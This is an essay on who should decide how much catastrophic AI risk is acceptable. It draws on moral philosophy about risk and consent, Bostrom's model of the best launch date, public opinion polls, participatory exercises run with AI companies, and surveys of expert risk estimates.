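A majority vote would remove most of the unilateralist's curse, but someone must first decide who gets to vote. In February 2026, Daily Maverick quoted Tristan Harris, who campaigns about the social effects of technology, as saying that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". A week earlier, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had told a summit in Delhi that the future of AI cannot be left to "the whims of a few billionaires".

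Harris assumes that people have a right to be asked before others put them at risk, but philosophers disagree about this. An invented example shows why the answer matters. Suppose an AI project has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. If it succeeds, new medicine gives a fortunate tenth of them 20 extra years of life each and everyone else three extra months. Suppose too that everyone has 40 years left to live, roughly the world average that Bostrom (2026) assumes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The 1% risk then reduces each person's life expectancy by 0.4 years, or nearly five months. On balance, the fortunate tenth can expect to gain 19.4 years each, while everyone else can expect to lose about two months.

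Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) starts by identifying who bears a risk, who benefits from it and who makes the decision. One person can have all three roles, and some combinations of roles are ethically troubling. In AI development, the developer's owners bear the risk, collect much of the benefit and make the decision, while most other people bear the same risk but gain little and have no say.

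### A right against risk

Most people believe they have a right not to be killed. If they also have a right that nobody raise their chance of being killed, then an AI project that raises it is wrong, but so is driving a car through a town. Hansson points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk that such a strict right would make society impossible. The right has to allow some small risks, but it is difficult to say which ones.

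In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) considered a rule that an act violates someone's rights if the expected harm to that person (its probability multiplied by its size) reaches some fixed amount. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the cutoff can be no higher than a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone is a penny's worth of expected harm, so the rule would forbid it. Nozick could not find a principled place to draw the line. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that later attempts have not got beyond philosophical sketches.

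Nozick also compared running trains with forcing passers-by to play Russian roulette. With enough chambers in the gun, the two are equally dangerous, but society allows trains because it values them more. The AI project is like a gun with a hundred chambers pointed at everyone. Someone has to judge whether an activity is valuable enough to allow, and separate individuals have no shared body entitled to do so. They also need such a body when many people each do something slightly risky, as when several AI developers each add a little risk. The total risk may be frightening even if no single act is, but banning every such act would be too strict. Even a theory that starts from individual rights therefore needs some way to decide collectively.

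### Consent

People can waive their rights, so the developer could ask everyone's permission, but this would give each person a veto. Hansson warns in his encyclopedia entry that a rule of actual consent would create "a society of stalemates", in which any resident could stop anyone else from driving. If only one person in ten million refused the AI project, there would still be 800 vetoes, and infants cannot consent at all. The vetoes would also stop a much better project, with equal benefits for all and a one-in-a-trillion risk.

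The mathematician Olle Häggström says in *Full speed ahead!* that requiring every person's consent to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would amount to a blanket prohibition. He instead proposes requiring the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

A majority's agreement is weaker than individual consent, because the minority still bears a risk that it refused. In the hypothetical project, nine-tenths of people can expect to lose, so a self-interested vote would stop it. But if 60% of people stood to gain the 20 years and the rest nothing, the vote would pass, and 40% of humanity would face a 1% chance of death for no benefit. Majority rule therefore needs some protection for the losers, usually compensation.

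### Compensation

Nozick lists three ways to treat a risky act. It may be forbidden, allowed if the person responsible compensates anyone who is actually harmed, or allowed if that person compensates everyone put at risk.

Compensation works for a broken window but is harder for a death, because the victim cannot collect it. Nozick suggests that people could benefit while alive by selling the right to the payment their estates would receive, and a company could buy up many such rights. But extinction would kill the victims, their heirs, the company's owners and the developer who owes the money. A promise to pay after extinction therefore costs the developer nothing and does not make it more careful.

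Paying everyone in advance at least makes sense, because they would be alive to spend the money. If people asked for $10,000 each to accept a 1% chance of death, the total would be $80 trillion, more than half of annual world economic output. Some people would refuse any amount, which would again give individuals a veto.

Full compensation may be unfair even if the developer can afford it. In Nozick's sense, it is just enough to leave people no worse off. If the developer paid the unlucky nine-tenths just enough to make up for their two months, almost all of the gain would stay with the developer and the fortunate tenth. Nozick considers this way of sharing the benefits unfair and arbitrary. A fairer payment would be the price people would have negotiated beforehand, and the best way to find that price is to negotiate. He would let someone act first and pay later only if asking first was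 impossible or very costly, and not always then. One reason is that people dread some harms even if they know they will be fully compensated, and a scheme that pays only the victims gives nothing to everyone else who was afraid.

Someone who is forbidden to act may also want compensation. Nozick thinks people who ban an activity sometimes owe compensation to those they stop, such as an epileptic who is no longer allowed to drive. But residents near a factory owe its owner nothing for stopping him from using a dangerous process. By the same reasoning, a public that blocked the AI project would not owe the developer its lost profits.

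### A fair exchange of risks

People put up with each other's driving without signing contracts or paying each other. Nozick discusses an explanation proposed by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, in which each person gains the right to impose normal risks of death on others in exchange for letting them do the same. Nozick thought this arrangement workable but somewhat unfair, for example to a child who dies in a road accident before getting to enjoy the benefits of driving.

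Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, uses a similar idea to propose a general rule that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. In his encyclopedia entry, he adds that people can exchange different kinds of risks and benefits. For example, someone who never drives may still benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

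The AI project fails this test, because nine-tenths of the people exposed to it can expect to lose. It could pass if the developer shared the benefits differently. Each person needs to gain nearly five months from a success to make up for the 1% risk, and everyone outside the fortunate tenth is about two months short. They would break even if each of the fortunate could transfer about 17 months of their 20 extra years to the others. People can't transfer months of life, but a developer can offer cheap medicine or a share of its profits. An equitable system would presumably have to leave most people better off, rather than just let them break even.

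Reciprocity is harder to arrange. A driver and a pedestrian can change places, but hardly anyone can build a frontier AI model and put its developer at a similar risk. Hansson's rule also sets a condition for acceptable risk without specifying who should judge whether the system is equitable. If the developer judges this, it can declare the arrangement fair to the public.

### What could be justified to each person

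Contractualists hold that an act is right if it follows principles that no affected person could reasonably reject. They compare objections one person at a time, so many small complaints do not add up to a large one. They disagree about whether to judge a risk by people's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by how people end up (*ex post*).

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines the ex ante view as one on which the strongest individual claim wins, and a claim's strength depends on what that person can expect from the policy. In the AI project, each member of the fortunate tenth has 19.4 years at stake and everyone else has two months, so the project goes ahead. It would still go ahead if only one person stood to gain the 20 years. The paper argues that this view has implications its own supporters would find very hard to accept, and it recommends an ex post approach.

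If we judge the project by its outcome for each person, someone who dies in the disaster loses 40 years of life and someone who goes without the medicine loses 20. The person who dies has the stronger objection, so the project is forbidden. But the same reasoning would forbid a vaccine that spares a million children a lifelong limp and kills ten of them, even if every parent would accept a one-in-100,000 risk of death for their own child.

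A softer version of the ex post view discounts an objection by the chance that the harm happens to anyone. With the vaccine, each child's risk is tiny but some child will almost certainly die, so the ex ante and ex post views still give different answers. In the AI project, either everyone dies or nobody does. The chance that a particular person dies and the chance that anyone dies are both 1%, so the softened view also allows the project. The contractualists' dispute matters a great deal for vaccines and traffic but may matter less for extinction.

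*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* suggests instead discounting objections only for objective risk, meaning chance that exists in the world, and not for risk that reflects ignorance. This could make the project harder to justify, because the way a developer built its AI system may already have settled whether the system will kill everyone, just as a coin under a cup has already landed. If so, the 1% only measures our ignorance of which outcome it is, and people's objections should count in full if the system is deadly and not at all if it is safe.

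Contractualists also have to explain why victims deserve compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot do so.

Another approach asks what people would agree to if they did not know who they would be. In John Harsanyi's version, they assume an equal chance of being anyone. They would have a one-in-ten chance of being among the fortunate and would gain 1.8 years on average, so they would accept the project. In John Rawls's version, they have no idea of the probabilities and choose the arrangement that makes the worst position as good as possible. They would probably refuse, because the project worsens the prospects of the people who gain least from it. Since the two versions can give opposite answers, an imaginary agreement is a poor substitute for asking real people. Hansson also doubts that these thought experiments help much with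 real risks, because uncertainty about who you are is very different from uncertainty about whether a machine is safe.

### Only the total

Utilitarians judge an act by its effect on everyone's welfare added together, and most handle risk by maximising the expected total. For them, the average gain of 1.8 years, or about 14 billion years of life across the world, justifies the project even though nine-tenths of people lose. They also hold that nobody is entitled to a say for its own sake, although asking people may produce better information or a decision that the public will put up with.

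Maximising the expected total also rules out some common kinds of caution. In an example from Hansson's encyclopedia entry, one policy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing one person and another has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing fifty. Someone who especially dreads large disasters might prefer the first, but its expected death toll is twice as high, so the rule forbids it. Under the same rule, exposing one person to a 90% chance of death is better than exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reports that most people are at least somewhat averse to risk in most situations. A decision-maker who maximises expected welfare would therefore impose a risk tolerance that most people do not share.

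The total also depends on whose welfare it includes. Suppose that if humanity survives, 80 billion future people will each live 70 years, and that the project would not benefit them. A 1% chance of extinction would then deprive them of 56 billion expected years of life, four times what the living gain, so a utilitarian who counts them should oppose the project.

### Foreigners and future people

None of these theories gives much reason to care which country a person at risk lives in. In practice, foreigners depend on their own governments to represent them, and some governments do not. A worldwide vote like the one Häggström's proposal suggests would include foreigners directly, but nobody has the authority to hold one.

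International law might give foreigners some protection. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the human right to life that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. The duty not to take life arbitrarily binds only states and their agents, not private developers, so the argument has to rest on a state's duty to control the companies within its reach. If courts accepted it, people abroad would have grounds for complaint against a government that let the project go ahead, which would be useful, but they would still have no vote on the project.

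Future people can take part only if someone living speaks for them. This raises a particular problem for contractualists, because if the project kills everyone, the people who would have been born never exist, and it is unclear who has an objection. A trustee could still argue for them in the body that decides, perhaps with the power to delay the decision. The trustee would probably care far more about survival than speed, since someone born in 2200 loses very little if better medicine arrives a few years later.

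It is unclear how many votes the trustee should have. If it had one for each of the 80 billion future people, they would outvote the living ten to one on everything, but if it had only one vote, they would hardly matter. A reply in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentions the idea of a "moral parliament", in which different moral views have their own caucuses. The view that future people matter equally could then have a fixed share of the seats, however many future people there are. Living people would still have to choose that share, which is a value judgement.

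### The cost of delay

Bostrom argues that stopping the development of superintelligent AI also puts lives at risk, because about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and such an AI might be able to prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. At the present rate, that many people die in less than 16 months. If the AI could prevent all those deaths, a delay of 16 months or more would lead to more deaths among people now alive than it prevented, even if it removed the risk completely.

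Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left without it and 1,400 years with it, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone. This holds when *x* is below about 97%.

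He then allows for waiting while researchers make the AI safer. Let *p* be the risk of launching today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The delay that gives people the longest lives on average is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative. If the risk starts at 20% and a year's work removes a fifth of whatever remains, the best delay is about three years. If it starts at 1%, waiting pays only if each year's work removes about nine-tenths or more of the remaining risk. Bostrom adds several refinements and still finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high. He favours moving quickly until the AI exists and then pausing briefly before full use, because researchers could learn most by studying the actual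 system.

The argument does establish that people who would die waiting have a claim to a say, and that a refusal to proceed needs justifying to them too. A defender of rights may answer that failing to save someone is less serious than killing them. That is plausible, but a ban also stops others from trying to save the sick.

The acceptable risk, however, depends heavily on who gets the medicine. For the nine-tenths of people who would gain only three months from the invented project, the same calculation is (1 − *x*) × 40.25 > 40. Their break-even risk is about 0.6% rather than 97%, so a 1% risk is too high for them. Bostrom also deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

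### Who makes the decision

A heart patient who chooses surgery risks only his own life, but a developer that launches a superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of people who would rather wait. Doctors may operate without consent on an unconscious patient who would die before they could ask, but there is still time to ask the public about AI. Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", and he guesses that most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Surveys and citizens' panels are a better way to find out.

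It matters who chooses the launch date because no date is best for everyone. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more.

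The people who decide may also get the estimate wrong. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* notes that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are mistaken may be a dominant part of the risk. If a developer estimates the risk at 1%, but there is a one-in-ten chance that its analysis is flawed and the true figure is 20%, an outsider should put the risk at 2.9%.

Physicists have faced a version of this problem. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have called off the first tests if the chance of destroying the world was more than three in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) found no calculation behind this figure. Later, some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. In the first version of their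 safety report, the physicists who reviewed the danger described an upper bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after Kent's criticism. They had strong theoretical reasons for thinking the real risk was far below this bound, but they had been willing to reassure the public with a figure that, taken alone, allowed for 600,000 expected deaths.

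Kent objected that scientists chosen by the people running an experiment were deciding, by their own standards, how much risk everyone else should accept. He wanted general agreement on acceptable limits before anyone proposed an experiment, and a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment. Under this arrangement, an AI developer could still present its risk estimate and argue that delay would lead to deaths, but the people who would bear the risk, and those who might die waiting, would have a say in whether to accept it.

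## Finding out what risk the public will accept

A survey could test Häggström's guess that most people would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI, but mostly about whether they like it and how fast it should develop. AI companies have invited members of the public to rank risks and suggest rules for chatbots. In the 1970s, one American city went further and asked a board of residents whether a risky kind of research should go ahead.

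### Opinions about speed and danger

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% took this view, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The figures in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from a February survey, were 63%, 19% and 2%. Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. If many of those who answer "too fast" had no real opinion, this option should have drawn some of them away, but their share was almost the same in both polls. (The polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough.)

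CBS News and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults in September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted AI development to stop completely, and that respondents generally preferred to slow it down. But most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Doing both would be hard unless China slowed down too.

People are warier of the most advanced systems. In autumn 2025, a polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The pollsters first described superhuman AI as systems that significantly outperform the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64% of people were "not bought in" to building it. This group includes the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and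 about 34% who would allow it after confirmation that it could be made safe and controllable. Only 16% were happy for companies to develop it in the normal way or as quickly as possible.

In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In Britain, Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and only about 9% named AI. The polls were taken in different countries and at different times, but they also asked different questions, and many people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until a pollster mentions it.

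### How the choices on offer change the answer

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the clearest evidence on wording. The institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and made them choose between two approaches to the most advanced AI at a time:

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
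| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for a ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. A campaigner could honestly quote either figure. The ban was also temporary, lasting until research proved more powerful systems safe, and a permanent one might have been less popular. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative included safety rules, although the wording of the ban was identical.

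In an earlier poll for the institute, reported in Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, 63% of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, about twice the 30% in Bryson Gillette's survey who thought nobody should ever build superhuman AI. Opinion may have changed in the two years between the polls, but Bryson Gillette's also let people answer that development could go ahead once it was safe.

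A poll's list of answers can also leave out popular ones. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. According to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, the tech industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26% and Congress with 24%. In Bryson Gillette's survey, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, none of which appears in Fox's reported results. The tech industry's first place in the Fox poll is not a sign of broad confidence, since Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans had "a lot" or "some" trust in businesses to use AI responsibly.

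People may also support contradictory proposals if a pollster asks about them separately. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 52% of AI workers supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among them, so some must have supported both.

A conjoint experiment reduces this problem by making people choose between packages of features. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents compare pairs of invented regulations whose features vary at random. One regulation might aim to protect people from AI harms and apply internationally, while the other promotes innovation and applies nationally. After enough choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters.

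The choice of sample matters too. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. In the ABC poll, younger people were more negative, with 65% of those under 30 thinking AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The polls asked different questions, but the institute also used online panels that people choose to join, whereas Ipsos recruits its panel at random. Relying on any one of these polls for the views of young people would be unwise.

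### Why an opinion is not a risk tolerance

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends eventually stating society's risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. "Too fast" is neither.

Suppose a pollster asks Ada, Bram, Chen and Dara whether AI is developing too fast, and each says yes if they think the risk is higher than they would accept. Bram thinks the risk is 1% and would accept only 0.1%, so he says yes. Dara thinks the risk is 3% and would accept 0.5%, so she also says yes. Ada and Chen say no. The pollster reports that half the public thinks AI is developing too fast, but a regulator can't tell from this how much risk anyone would accept. If a good experiment then showed that the true risk was 0.3%, Dara would change her answer to no, but Bram would still say yes.

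To measure tolerance, a survey has to specify both the risk and the reward, as Häggström's question does. The pollster could describe the same benefit to everyone and randomly vary the chance of disaster between respondents. Suppose 70% of people would accept a risk of one in 10,000, 50% would accept one in 1,000 and 20% would accept one in 100. The median tolerance for that benefit would be one in 1,000. But people often respond to small probabilities as if they were all the same. If the same share accepted one in 100 and one in 10,000, the pollster would have measured people's general attitude to AI rather than the highest risk they would accept.

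Risk estimates can also change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who chose to attend an event at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Neither figure can be taken as the public's view, but the change suggests that a poll on a regulator's limit should state the risk instead of letting people supply their own estimates.

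People can show little interest in extinction without accepting the risk of it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while extinction had the least in every demographic group. One explanation in the paper is that people avoid thinking about death. A campaigner might sensibly talk about jobs instead, but a regulator who did so would learn little about how much extinction risk people would accept.

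Official bodies have begun to ask about limits. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) describes a survey in which 166 experts rated 98 statements about thresholds, alongside an open public consultation. Such a consultation can collect ideas that the experts missed, but it includes only people who choose to respond, so it can't show what the public as a whole would accept.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* advises developers to consult the public when they set their own risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed developers' policies and found none that documented a process for setting a risk tolerance. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that unless society has accepted a risk tolerance, developers can use the language of safety to defend speculative limits that nobody can verify.

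### Public input for OpenAI and Anthropic

Polls do not give people time to learn or hear each other's reasons, and nobody has to act on the results. In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology, tried to improve on this. It asked 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, to complete a sentence about what it would take to make AI safe. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider the results and respond to them.

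The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a two-week exercise held in June. Participants used a website to choose the statement they preferred from each pair, and they could add statements of their own. The site ranked all 136 statements by how often each one won. The top statement was about making sure that people understand AI and do not rely too much on something they don't understand. A call for sufficient regulation came second, and a call to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild" came last. On average, statements about oversight, understanding and governance ranked above those about any particular risk. Among the risks, people cared most about misuse.

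Six participants then joined a discussion with OpenAI. One said that she was already becoming dependent on ChatGPT and worried that people would lose the ability to form their own opinions. Another feared that people would lose control over their lives as governments and others came to rely on AI for decisions. The participants could explain their reasons, which they could not do in a ranking, although the organisers had selected the six from people who volunteered and were available.

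A company can use a ranking to choose which problem to work on first, but not to decide whether to stop. Participants could have ranked the risks in the same order whether they all thought every risk tolerable or all thought every risk intolerable.

OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation. The rest of its published response mostly listed work it was already doing, such as its grants to ten teams developing ways to collect democratic input. OpenAI did not name any decision that the exercise had changed.

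In the same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to behave. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models. Obsolete, a publication critical of the AI industry, calls this kind of input little more than "market research", because the company decides whether and how to use it. That is a little unfair, because the exercise did change the product, though Anthropic still chose which change to make.

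In late 2023, Meta and researchers at Stanford held a more international forum, where about 1,500 people from four countries discussed how chatbots should behave. Like the other two exercises, it was based on the assumption that companies would build the technology.

### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 Harvard University planned to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Scientists had already agreed on safety guidelines at Asilomar without consulting the people who lived near their laboratories. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings that summer. The city council then called for a pause on the riskier experiments and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it.

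The board's members were local residents with no stake in the research, including a nurse, an engineer and a businessman. They spent more than 100 hours on the issue, and heard and questioned scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra local precautions such as monitoring the health of laboratory workers. The council made these conditions law the following month.

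The board judged a particular activity, decided what would make the risk acceptable and advised the council, which could enforce its advice. It did not produce a numerical risk tolerance. The scientists had good reason to answer the board's questions because the council could have imposed a ban if the board had recommended one.

Doing this for frontier AI would be much harder. The board studied one kind of research in one city, and its members could rely on federal guidelines that specialists had already written. Even so, an organism that escaped from a laboratory could have spread to neighbouring Boston and Somerville, whose residents had no seat on the board. An AI company can also move a training run more easily than Harvard could have moved its biology department.

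### Signs that public input will not count

A member of the public could ask four questions before joining an exercise like these. The first is who wrote the options. The Collective Intelligence Project wrote 92 of the 136 statements in its exercise with OpenAI and designed them to lead to tests that a company could run on its models. This agenda only partly limited participants, because they could add their own statements. They wrote all five of the top statements, and their main concerns went well beyond model tests. An organiser who had not allowed people to add statements would have missed those concerns and might not have known it.

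Another question is whether anyone has said in advance which results would change a decision. OpenAI promised only to consider the results and respond, which it did. Obsolete quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February 2026 that representative government could have input into Claude's constitution, but that he "wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow". Cambridge avoided this problem by pausing the riskier experiments while its board worked, so delay was mainly a problem for those who wanted to go ahead.

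The third question is whether the participants come from the same places as the people at risk. A national sample may suit a national law, but a catastrophe caused by an American model could kill people anywhere. If Americans expect to get most of the benefits, they might reasonably accept a higher risk than people in Kenya or Peru would, and a representative American sample would not show the difference.

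Finally, people should check whether any answer on offer would stop the project. One participant in the OpenAI exercise wrote that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". The organisers removed the statement under a rule against statements they could not act on. The rule was set beforehand and made sense for an exercise about designing tests, but it meant that nobody could vote for the most cautious position. Obsolete argues that companies across the industry ask people how to adjust AI and never whether it should exist. Even when Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

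Obsolete also claims that the public would never vote to build AI designed to replace human workers. Pollsters did not ask that question, so the polls do not settle it, but they do suggest that many people would give a conditional answer. In Bryson Gillette's survey, more people would allow superhuman AI once it was safe than would forbid it forever. People with that conditional view could not express it on a ballot that offered only "build it" and "never build it".

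### Should the public vote on technology?

In a television interview in November 2025, Amodei said he was deeply uncomfortable that a few people were making decisions about AI. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). A column in Townhall (2026), a conservative publication, argues that no one should have elected them. It claims that fear outweighs everything else when people vote on an invention, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. It adds that most voters cannot see where technology is heading, and that they already influence it through the market, "a different form of democracy" through which companies learn what people want.

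The public sometimes rejects a technology out of caution. In 1978 Austrians narrowly voted against switching on a nuclear power station that the country had already built. But the Cambridge board, which began work in an alarmed city, approved the research, and many biotechnology companies later settled there. Americans who say that AI is moving too fast can also see its advantages. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts.

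Voters can decide how much risk they will accept without predicting how technology will develop. A voter who doesn't know how a model works can still decide that a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster is too high, and leave specialists to judge whether a given model exceeds that limit. Voters are bad at predicting technology, and experts often are too, but experts are better placed than most voters to estimate how likely a model is to cause harm.

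The market argument is mistaken because buying a product is different from accepting a risk that someone else creates. Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month and is worth $30 to a customer, who would also pay $50 a month to be free of the risk that its developer creates. If she cancels, she loses $10 of benefit each month and the risk stays almost the same, so she keeps her subscription. Ten million customers like her would appear to support the company, although every one of them would prefer a world without the product and its risk. People who have never used a chatbot bear the same risk and can't object by cancelling a subscription.

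The ABC poll suggests that such customers could exist. It found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, while 50% thought it was good for them personally. These figures add up to 107%, so at least about 7% must hold both views. Their purchases would reflect only how AI affects them personally.

Older evidence suggests that people treat chosen and imposed risks differently. In 1969, the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable levels of risk from people's behavior. He concluded that for similar benefits, people would accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as generating electricity. Later researchers disputed the size of this gap, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* notes that Starr himself thought the risks people accept depend on how they perceive them.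 If he was even roughly right, a company that used its sales to measure the public's risk tolerance would greatly overestimate it.

Townhall allows for a government that regulates the effects of what companies build, and says that democracy should be used to decide who holds power and how far that power reaches. The ability to expose everyone to a possible catastrophe is a form of power, so by this standard the public should have a say in its limits. Voters or a citizens' board could help set a limit on risk and the conditions for changing it, without a referendum on every new model. Companies could then compete freely to build products that stay within the limit.

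## Combining conflicting estimates and conflicting tolerances

If a citizens' board set a limit on AI risk, it would need specialists to judge whether a given project exceeded it, and the specialists disagree. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists individual estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, ranging from under 0.01% (computer scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). The board's own members would also disagree about how much risk is worth taking. The board could average the estimates and the tolerances, but there are several kinds of average, and a group that averages both can reject a project that every member approves.

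### What the experts estimate

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It asked researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

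Answers varied very widely around the medians. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 round ran from 0% to 70%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about that round with the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% figure was only the median, and the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future.

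The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks a standing panel narrower questions. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. For a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median estimate was 62%.

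A committee therefore has to fix the event and the deadline before it compares any numbers. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, found that they gave each of 18 types of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe in that study, so its estimates are less alarming than they sound next to the panel's 1% by 2030 under rapid progress.

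Forecasters may still disagree after discussion, even when they use the same definitions. In 2022 the institute held a four-month tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, according to Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe of the same size by 2100 was 2.13%, while the AI specialists' was 12%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the organisers had hoped discussion and cash prizes would bring the two groups' estimates together, but in most categories of risk they didn't converge.

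The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI in particular. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that, after weeks of discussion, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Much of the disagreement was about how soon the danger would arrive. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

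The experts are also unsure of their own answers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts explained about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty explained the rest. Picking the best expert would therefore still leave much doubt.

### One number or several

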